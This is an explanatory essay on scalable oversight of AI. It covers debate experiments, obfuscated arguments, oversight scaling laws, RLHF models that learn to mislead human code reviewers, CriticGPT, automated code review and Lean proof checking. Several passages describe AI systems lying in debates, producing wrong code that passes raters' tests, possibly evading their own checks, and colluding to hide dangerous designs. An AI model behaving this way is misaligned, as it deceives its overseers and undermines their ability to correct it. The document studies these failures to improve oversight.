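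An agent can also win by refuting one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. Irving and colleagues admit this is awkward when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

In the case of the robot hand, a second agent could have won by showing the raters the gap between the fingers and the ball, but it would have needed a way to do so, such as another camera angle. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the result.

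### What debate could settle in theory

Leike and colleagues described their trees of helpers with alternating quantifiers ("there is" and "for every"). Six months earlier, Irving and colleagues had described debate the same way, with a fast program in place of the judge. Each statement in a debate adds one more quantifier, because Alice needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply from Bob.

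PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in this class if the number of statements may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, because for each problem there is a quick judge for whom perfect play leads to the correct answer.

In their example, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now says there are 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100. Only 79, 83, 89 and 97 are prime in the upper range, so Bob challenges that count. After at most five more splits, Alice has to defend a false claim about a single number, for instance that 99 is prime. The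 judge checks that 99 is 9 times 11, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. Counting the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 splits, so the judge's work grows very slowly as the range gets larger. If Alice tells the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since a person is not an error-free program and no trained model will play perfectly. The theorem also lets both agents use unlimited computation. In the example, Bob has to know the correct counts to know which half to challenge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) instead gives rules under which the agent arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even with limited computation.

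### Debates about six pixels

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images. They also could not find agents that reasoned better than the judge, so they gave the agents more information. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six inked pixels chosen at random, which it did with 59.4 percent accuracy.

In the debate, two agents saw the whole digit. One argued for the true label and the other for a false one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal and could not lie about them. With six pixels from the debate, the judge sided with the honest agent on 88.9 percent of images. The test was quite strict, since the liar won an image if any of the nine false labels fooled the judge. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

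The honest agent did much better when the liar had to choose its lie in advance. When the liar could change its story during the game, the honest agent won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games. Most of the successful lies involved a few digits, such as calling a 5 an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the honest agent could reveal only pixels with ink. To prove that a digit is not an 8, it would have had to show an empty spot where an 8 has ink.

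They also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult. Suppose the honest player says a spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest player can ask why the area just above it isn't green. Each new lie has to fit everything the judge has already learned, whereas the honest player can just look at the photo.

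### Debates about hidden stories

QuALITY was a harder test because the debaters could argue in words. In early experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that reading one or two rounds of arguments did not help people answer QuALITY's hard questions.

Michael and colleagues (2023) tried longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two people who had read the story debated in front of a judge who had not, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half.

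Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with a consultant, and the debates were about a third shorter. In the debates, 46 percent of errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a better debater would presumably avoid. With consultants, 52 percent came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would probably do more often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

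*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results with AI debaters. Language models debated the same kind of question, and a program marked each quotation that appeared in the story. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent when they answered without the story or a debate. When weaker language models judged instead, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, although it could have helped debaters defending wrong answers just as much.

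The marked quotations probably explain part of this. Suppose the question is why a captain refuses to land on a planet. The liar says the captain fears an infection and quotes a line about a dead crew. The honest debater then quotes a later line where the captain admits killing them. The judge no longer has to trust either debater, because both quotations are genuine and the second explains the first.

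On a difficult maths problem, the judge can see the whole question but lacks the ability to solve it, and no quotation can supply that ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested whether this difference matters, again with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On maths, programming, logic and questions about images, where nothing was hidden, the comparison with the judge alone gave mixed results.

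So the experiments on stories are better evidence about hidden information than about superior ability. Irving and colleagues substituted one for the other in 2018 because they had no agents better than people at the tasks they wanted to study. Many developers now have such agents, so there is less need to use hidden texts as a substitute.

Most of these experiments also asked the judge to choose between two answers, as *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes. Someone who asks for a long report on public policy, an example from *Empirical Progress on Debate*, has no set of answers to choose from. Irving and colleagues suggest that each agent could write a full report at the start and then reveal only the disputed parts. An agent could then at least warn the judge about a dangerous passage without showing the rest, provided that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

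### Judges who already have an opinion

Few readers have strong feelings about the captain of a fictional ship. Irving and colleagues worried about questions where people do, since people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. They suggested remedies such as having several judges vote or giving more weight to people who judge well.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges whose prior beliefs differed. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, while a single AI consultant lowered it by 1.3 percent. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 percent accurate after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the people themselves.

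Those models may already have been able to identify the true claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore compared judges' answers with their earlier judgments. In the study, 507 people and a set of AI judges considered debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but weaker AI judges did not improve. People who were less confident at the start benefited more.

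Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise provides no evidence for the researchers' claim that the benefit carried over. Even in the main result, judges were wrong about two times in five.

The finding about AI judges matters because developers want models to do most of the judging. A judge that keeps its first opinion whatever the debaters show it is of little use in a tree of evaluators or for training a reward model on verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging. In its setup, a weak judge sees a problem and a proposed answer and gives the answer a reward, either alone or after hearing from a critic. This is closer to how developers would use debate in training, because the judge's verdict becomes the reward.

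### How success falls as the gap grows

A method that works when the debaters are slightly better than the judge may fail when they are much better. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of

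1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

so a player who is 400 points weaker wins about 9 percent of the time, leaving draws aside.

Engels and colleagues found that as a model's general ability increases, its rating in a particular oversight game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises roughly in a straight line, and finally levels off. Games in which the stronger side gains little from extra ability are better for the overseer.

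They then asked whether a chain of models could help. A trusted model oversees one that is somewhat stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one. Each step is safer because the gap between the two models is smaller, but the chain works only if every step succeeds.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the rules favour the overseer by the equivalent of 400 points, and the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Overseeing it directly works half the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps works 76 percent of the time, and both work 58 percent of the time. With three steps, each works 82 percent of the time, but all three work only 56 percent of the time. Adding more steps lowers the overall success rate further.

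Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points. It was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the deception game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4 percent for a war game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate had the highest rate, but that the rates for all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

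A 52 percent chance of success is not much to rely on if one failure is catastrophic. The exact figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from fitting curves to particular games between particular models, and different rules could change it a lot. It also assumes that the same curves hold for models far stronger than those tested.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The most serious theoretical objection to debate came from people who were trying to make it work. Irving had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people, and he described the results in an 80,000 Hours interview that Tom Reed recorded in June 2026. Barnes's debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. When dishonest debaters found a winning trick, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. For example, some dishonest debaters used an ambiguous word and changed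 its meaning halfway through the debate. The new rules let the honest debater question an earlier version of the opponent, who didn't know how the debate had gone and so couldn't adjust the meaning.

One trick survived, in which a dishonest debater would present a long, complicated argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater could tell that something was wrong but not where, and the dishonest one often didn't know either. The dishonest debater could then say that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

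Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can show with a quick test that it isn't prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, but nobody knows which one. Finding out would mean factoring the number, which would take far too long by any published method.

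Bob has to challenge one range and has a 1 percent chance of choosing correctly. That range is still enormous, so Alice splits it into 100 again. After five rounds, the chance that Bob has chosen correctly every time is 1 in 10 billion. If he ever guesses wrong, Alice is defending a true statement and can win the debate, or at least cannot be caught lying.

In this case Bob could show the judge the test. Barnes's physics debates had no such shortcut, and many important questions don't either. Bob can still say that the argument contains a flaw he can't find, but a liar could say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge believes such complaints, honest agents can never win with a long argument, but if the judge ignores them, dishonest agents can.

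Lies may not be easier to refute than to tell when the debaters have limited computation. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computation. A real agent, even one far more capable than people, may be unable to find an error that its opponent produced with little effort. Making the agent smarter does not necessarily help, because the liar may be a copy of it and can then build a harder argument.

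Questions about stories seldom lead to obfuscated arguments. The answer to a question about a captain's motives usually rests on a few passages, and a debater who has read them can quote them. Strong results on QuALITY are therefore little evidence that debate would still work against obfuscated arguments in physics or medicine. Irving has written that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments, with or without debate, lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. He hopes for more studies with people and for datasets designed to provoke it.

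Current AI debates may also be too short for the problem to appear. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy declines, while people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points.

### Betting on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed new rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In a simplified version, the debate goes as follows:

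1. Alice, the prover, supports her main claim by splitting it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks an estimate that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that smaller claim, which Alice splits up in turn, until the judge can check something directly.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob doesn't know which of the 100 ranges contains a factor, so he says that each of Alice's claims is 99 percent likely to be true. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the probability that her main claim is true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To defeat Bob, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is badly wrong. The only such estimate is the one for the range with the factor, and she doesn't know which range that is. Even if she did, exposing the error would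 prove that the number isn't prime. Not knowing where the flaw is protected Alice under the old rules, but now it prevents her from rebutting Bob.

But the same arithmetic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose the number really is prime, so all 100 claims are true. Bob can again say 99 percent for each, and the main claim again comes out at 37 percent. Each of his estimates is only one percentage point too low, an error too small for Alice to prove, so she loses even though she was right.

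Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that Alice has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the estimates shift slightly. A chain in which all 100 steps must hold is unstable. If a detective instead has 100 independent clues about who committed a murder, and any 60 of them are enough to identify the killer, the argument is stable because its conclusion stays almost certain whether each clue is 99 or 100 percent likely to be right. Clues that all come from the same witness would not count as independent.

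Alice must also be able to work out whether the smaller claims are true. Irving explains that without this condition, almost any argument could be made stable on paper, because an algebraic technique for rewriting problems always produces plenty of independent evidence. A real agent might not be able to calculate that evidence.

Under these assumptions, the honest agent can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, which is a real improvement on the original rules. The open question is now whether important truths have stable arguments, rather than whether agents can find every flaw, and nobody knows how often they do. Many scientific conclusions probably have stable arguments, since several kinds of evidence support them, but long calculations often do not. The judge still has to get the last step right.

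A year after this proposal, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. In Irving's view, none of the methods developers use to have models supervise other models is certain to work at scale, and nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a simplified mathematical setting.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of attempts to align very capable AI, at the ILIAD III conference. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. The LessWrong user gustaf published a record of the debate in November (*Transcript*, 2026). The two began by stating beliefs they expected each other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed.

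Yudkowsky opened by saying that neither current human institutions nor any that closely resemble them can align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Resolution, the research organisation where Irving is chief scientist, and then scalable oversight in depth.

In the June interview, Irving said that AI development should slow down immediately, and expected a sudden shift in how models behave once they pass human ability. The labs' current mixture of oversight, character training and monitoring could work, but nobody has a strong argument that it will. Resolution plans to study the difficult cases before they arrive, by describing them mathematically and designing small experiments that reproduce a single obstacle. If it can show that one method of oversight fails against obfuscated arguments and another succeeds, a lab can test the better method on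 its own models.

So the disagreement is mainly about whether research of this kind can succeed, rather than whether today's methods are good enough. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to doubt that it can. He argued that people can be manipulated and cannot work out the results of carrying out a plan designed by a much smarter system. He also argued that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can coordinate. One system could hide something dangerous in a design, and the system checking it could let it through in return for a share of the benefits.

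The rules of debate offer some protection against such a deal, because within the game one agent's gain is the other's loss. If both agents kept quiet about each other's lies, an agent that started exposing them would win more often, and training would favour it. But the bargain Yudkowsky describes concerns what happens outside the game, such as who controls resources after people act on the advice. An agent that cared enough about that might accept losing a debate. Training would penalise this only if its opponent did not make the same choice.

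## Computer programs that pass review and are wrong

The judge in the debate experiments had not read the story, and the camera angle hid the gap between the robot hand and the ball. A programmer who reviews code can read every line and run the program, but may still approve one that doesn't work because they run out of time or attention before finding the mistake.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes mistakes harder to find. They used reinforcement learning to further train two small language models, one that wrote Python programs and one that answered questions about passages from QuALITY. People then judged each model's work from before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced it.

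Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The passages went to 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They could see the whole passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

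After training, people approved the models' work more often, although it was barely more likely to be correct. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
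| Reading, reward from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

With only two answers to choose from, raters who were wrong 58.5 percent of the time would have done better by tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with reward models learned from human ratings. They did not have enough ratings to do this for programs, so they watched how people checked code in a pilot study. People wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as closely as two people's verdicts matched each other.

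As one might expect, a model rewarded for passing two easy tests learns to write programs that pass easy tests. More worryingly, its wrong programs also passed the tests that raters made up during the experiment, which were not used in training. The reward was to blame, because when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's work improved and its mistakes fooled people far less often.

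### Why the wrong programs were harder to fault

Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a rater tried, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. A program that fails on 2 percent of inputs will pass five randomly chosen tests about 90 percent of the time. Raters also favoured small, simple inputs, and the remaining errors could be in cases they seldom tried.

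Common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, also became rarer. Raters often checked for these first, so a program without them seemed more trustworthy. The wrong programs were harder to read too, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests.

The raters put slightly more effort into reviewing programs from the trained model than into the earlier ones. They spent an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

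Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The same kind of detector had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing here. Perhaps the model had no internal sign of deceit to detect, because training had simply favoured programs with errors that people miss.

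Both models were tiny by current standards. Reviewers would catch more errors in an hour than in ten minutes, but few can spend an hour on every change.

### Models trained to criticise

A second model can help by pointing to a possible mistake, which the reviewer then only has to check. This is the first step of recursive reward modelling, and OpenAI tried it on summaries before code. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. People looking for flaws in a summary saw eight of the model's criticisms and could use, edit or ignore them.

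With the model's criticisms to help them, people found about 50 percent more flaws. Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had planted. Raters found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with the model's help. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73 percent of the criticisms made without help to be valid, and 71 percent of those made with it, so the extra criticisms were not just noise.

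The study also tested whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. The model wrote two summaries, criticized each one, and scored how likely each was to contain a flaw. The researchers then chose between the summaries in two ways, once using the model's scores and once using a person's judgment of how serious its criticisms were. If choosing by score gives better summaries, the scores contain information that is missing from the criticisms.

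Picking by score gave better summaries, and the gap was about as large for bigger models as for smaller ones. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but the reverse was true of adding numbers and answering reading questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate" as criticism. That would be a serious problem for a helper, since a person can check a claim that line 40 is wrong but can do little with a bare score. However, the model may not have noticed a specific flaw. The researchers suggest it may have recognised the style of a labeller whose summaries tended to be poor.

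### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI turned to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that takes a question and an answer and comments on specific parts of the answer. Someone had to rate those comments, but a rater who misses a bug will not penalise a critic for missing it too.

Contractors planted a subtle bug in code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had found it in review. They also ran an existing critic model on the altered code and were asked to keep only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Raters who later compared criticisms of the code could read the contractor's description, so they knew what a good critic should find.

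Raters compared four criticisms side by side without knowing who had written them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model was trained to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to write criticisms that scored highly on that model.

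In the main tests, CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, but also to unfamiliar programming libraries and the difficulty of some planted bugs.

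CriticGPT also invented many more bugs than people did. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to hit the real bug, but also to waste the reviewer's time or talk them out of a correct judgement. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate criticisms and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *w* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *w* favours longer criticisms, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training.

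People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote far more complete reviews than people working alone. Those who used CriticGPT contributed mainly by deleting some of its claims, so their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs.

CriticGPT also helped outside programming. OpenAI ran it on answers in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a criticism rated them that poorly only 6 percent of the time.

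The study did not show that training with CriticGPT's help produces a model that writes better code. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would improve the model, but noted that a critic might also introduce consistent errors. The programs were also short, and each bug could usually be traced to one place.

### Automated review at OpenAI

OpenAI has largely superseded CriticGPT with a reviewer trained as part of its Codex coding models, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). CriticGPT was given one short answer, whereas the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code. In human evaluations, these abilities helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

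The reviewer checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. By October 2025 it was checking every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. When it comments on a pull request, the author changes the code about 53 percent of the time.

OpenAI deliberately lets some real bugs through because programmers ignore a reviewer that complains too often. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

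value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a real bug now saves an hour, checking a review comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes through distraction and lost trust. The comment is then worth making if it is more than about 21 percent likely to be right. If the fix would save only five minutes, the comment is never worth making.

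OpenAI uses more sensitive checks during training than on real changes, because a false alarm about a model's practice program does not annoy anyone. A clean review of a real change therefore means only that the reviewer found nothing worth interrupting someone about. OpenAI warns teams not to treat it as a guarantee.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

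The researchers found little sign that developers were gaming the target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, but could not tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. People still approved about half of pull requests without a comment, so the typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these approvals as before.

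Human reviewers are also commenting less on open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories used in AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with traceable AI use as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. For other pull requests, the figure was 46 percent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling so many changes.

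### Whether reverts measure quality

If this AI-written code were bad, one might expect the company to undo more of it. He and colleagues found that reverts, which are pull requests that cancel earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. This is mildly reassuring, though it is not quite the same as the share of changes that someone later undid, which they did not track.

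A change gets reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. An undiscovered security hole therefore counts as a success, as does tangled code that works today but will take a week to modify next year. The measure also depends on people's attention, which had become scarcer.

Developers can repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. At the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, the study estimates that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, all pull requests by 1.8, and bug fixes by 2.6. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects that developers now had time to address, or new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the company's records of reported problems.

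He et al. checked whether developers were unusually likely to open a bug fix, compared with a new feature, within two weeks of merging an AI-written change. The developers were not, although this comparison cannot show whether the fix touched the same code. The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it cannot rule out a gradual decline.

### Passing the tests

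Tests seem like a better measure than reverts because they run the program and do not depend on anyone noticing a failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research finding that experienced developers overseeing coding agents often assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how often the maintainers who run software projects would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with its own tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR found that they would not have merged about half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

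That adjustment makes a large difference. Without knowing who had written the code, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent. They objected to some AI-written code because of style or project conventions, and to some because it failed to solve the problem or broke something else. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study therefore shows that passing tests is much easier than passing review, but it does not show that half of the AI-written code that passes tests is wrong.

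Real projects accept agents' work more often. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found an acceptance rate of 83.8 percent. A rejection is weak evidence of a fault, because most rejections in that study stemmed from the project's circumstances, such as someone else having already made the change. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), the most common reason was likewise that the fix was no longer relevant, and 17.3 percent of 306 pull requests had been inactive for too long.

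Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the speed of 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with added tests, those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the change had any effect. Nearly half of the changes altered what the program did on inputs that their tests did not cover.

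### Current AI reviewers on wrong code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort. They could read the code and write and run tests, but could not see the stricter tests.

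Even at high effort, Opus, the largest model, accepted 45 percent of the wrong changes, Sonnet 49 percent and Haiku 51 percent. At low effort, they accepted 67, 65 and 78 percent, respectively. False alarms were much rarer, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes.

The stricter tests rejected 16.7 percent of the wider pool of Django changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. If Opus at high effort reviewed that pool and raised false alarms at the reviewers' average rate, about 9 percent of the changes it accepted would still be wrong. This is a useful reduction for a few cents per review, but a lot of wrong code would still be approved.

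The true figure could be lower, because for 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes, the original request may not have called for what the failing test checks. OpenAI has pointed out the same weakness in tests taken from pull requests. Programmers write these tests to check one particular solution, so the tests can reject other valid ones. Judging the reviewer also requires someone to decide what the user wanted, which is the original problem. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer to approve code, so they had little reason to make the reviewers look bad.

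### A reviewer with the author's blind spots

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so it may miss the same error twice. For example, if it writes code that fails to account for a library function changing the list it receives, it may miss that mistake in review too.

A model can criticise its own work, so this objection goes too far if it means otherwise. The model in the summarising study found flaws in its own summaries, and CriticGPT started from the same pre-trained model as the ChatGPT whose errors it caught. People also find mistakes when they reread their own work. Writing a program requires getting everything right at once, whereas a reviewer can concentrate on one suspicious line and run it. This works well for slips but much less well for misunderstandings, because the reviewer may approve the faulty line for the same reason that the author wrote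 it.

Trębacz and colleagues found that 46 percent of an automated reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led to a change, compared with 53 percent on human-written ones. They also gave the reviewer code with known bugs and varied how much computation it could use. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as they cut the computation.

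Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would bugs in Codex's code that are harder for any reviewer to find. To tell the two explanations apart, reviewers from other developers would have to check the same code. If they also did worse on Codex's code, its bugs would simply be harder to find. The test also used only bugs that people had already identified, so it could not include mistakes that both people and the model overlook. OpenAI interprets the results as showing that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code.

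Using a different model to review the code might help less than one would hope. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models working on the same task also face the same difficulties, and they share much of their training data. In a 2025 study, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions were mostly from exams, so the figure may not apply to code review.

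The benefit of using more than one reviewer depends on how many errors the reviewers share, as with the agents voting on a chip design. If two reviewers each accept 45 percent of wrong changes, about 20 percent get past both when their errors are independent, and 45 percent do when they always miss the same ones.

Training a model against a reviewer can make the blind spots they share more important over time. Suppose the model's code contains 80 slips and 20 misunderstandings, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the slips and none of the misunderstandings. It catches 72 of the 100 errors. If training then removes the kinds of error it caught, 8 slips and 20 misunderstandings remain, and the reviewer now catches only about a quarter of them. The developer sees complaints fall from 72 to 7 and may conclude that errors have fallen by about 90 percent, when they have fallen by 72 percent.

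OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds real problems in Codex's code and in human-written code. If the rate for Codex's code fell, Codex could have improved or it could have learned to avoid its own checks, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure such avoidance. Planted bugs would not settle which had happened, because people choose them and they may not resemble the model's own misunderstandings. Bugs that users report months later would be better evidence, if developers recorded which model wrote the code and which approved it.

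Developers can also add checks that do not depend on a model's opinion. They can run the program, although someone still has to choose the inputs. For some programs, a computer can check a proof that covers every input.

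## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a mathematical argument follows from the steps before it. It lets people rely on a proof they could not follow themselves, even if an AI system wrote it. Lean, which first appeared in 2013, is the proof checker mathematicians have adopted most widely. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result their work depends on.

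### How Lean checks a proof

The sum of two even numbers is even. If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*. So *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is even. A person or an AI system writes this argument in Lean's language. Lean expands it into steps that each apply a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the writer put 2(*k* − *m*) at the end, the kernel would reject the proof.

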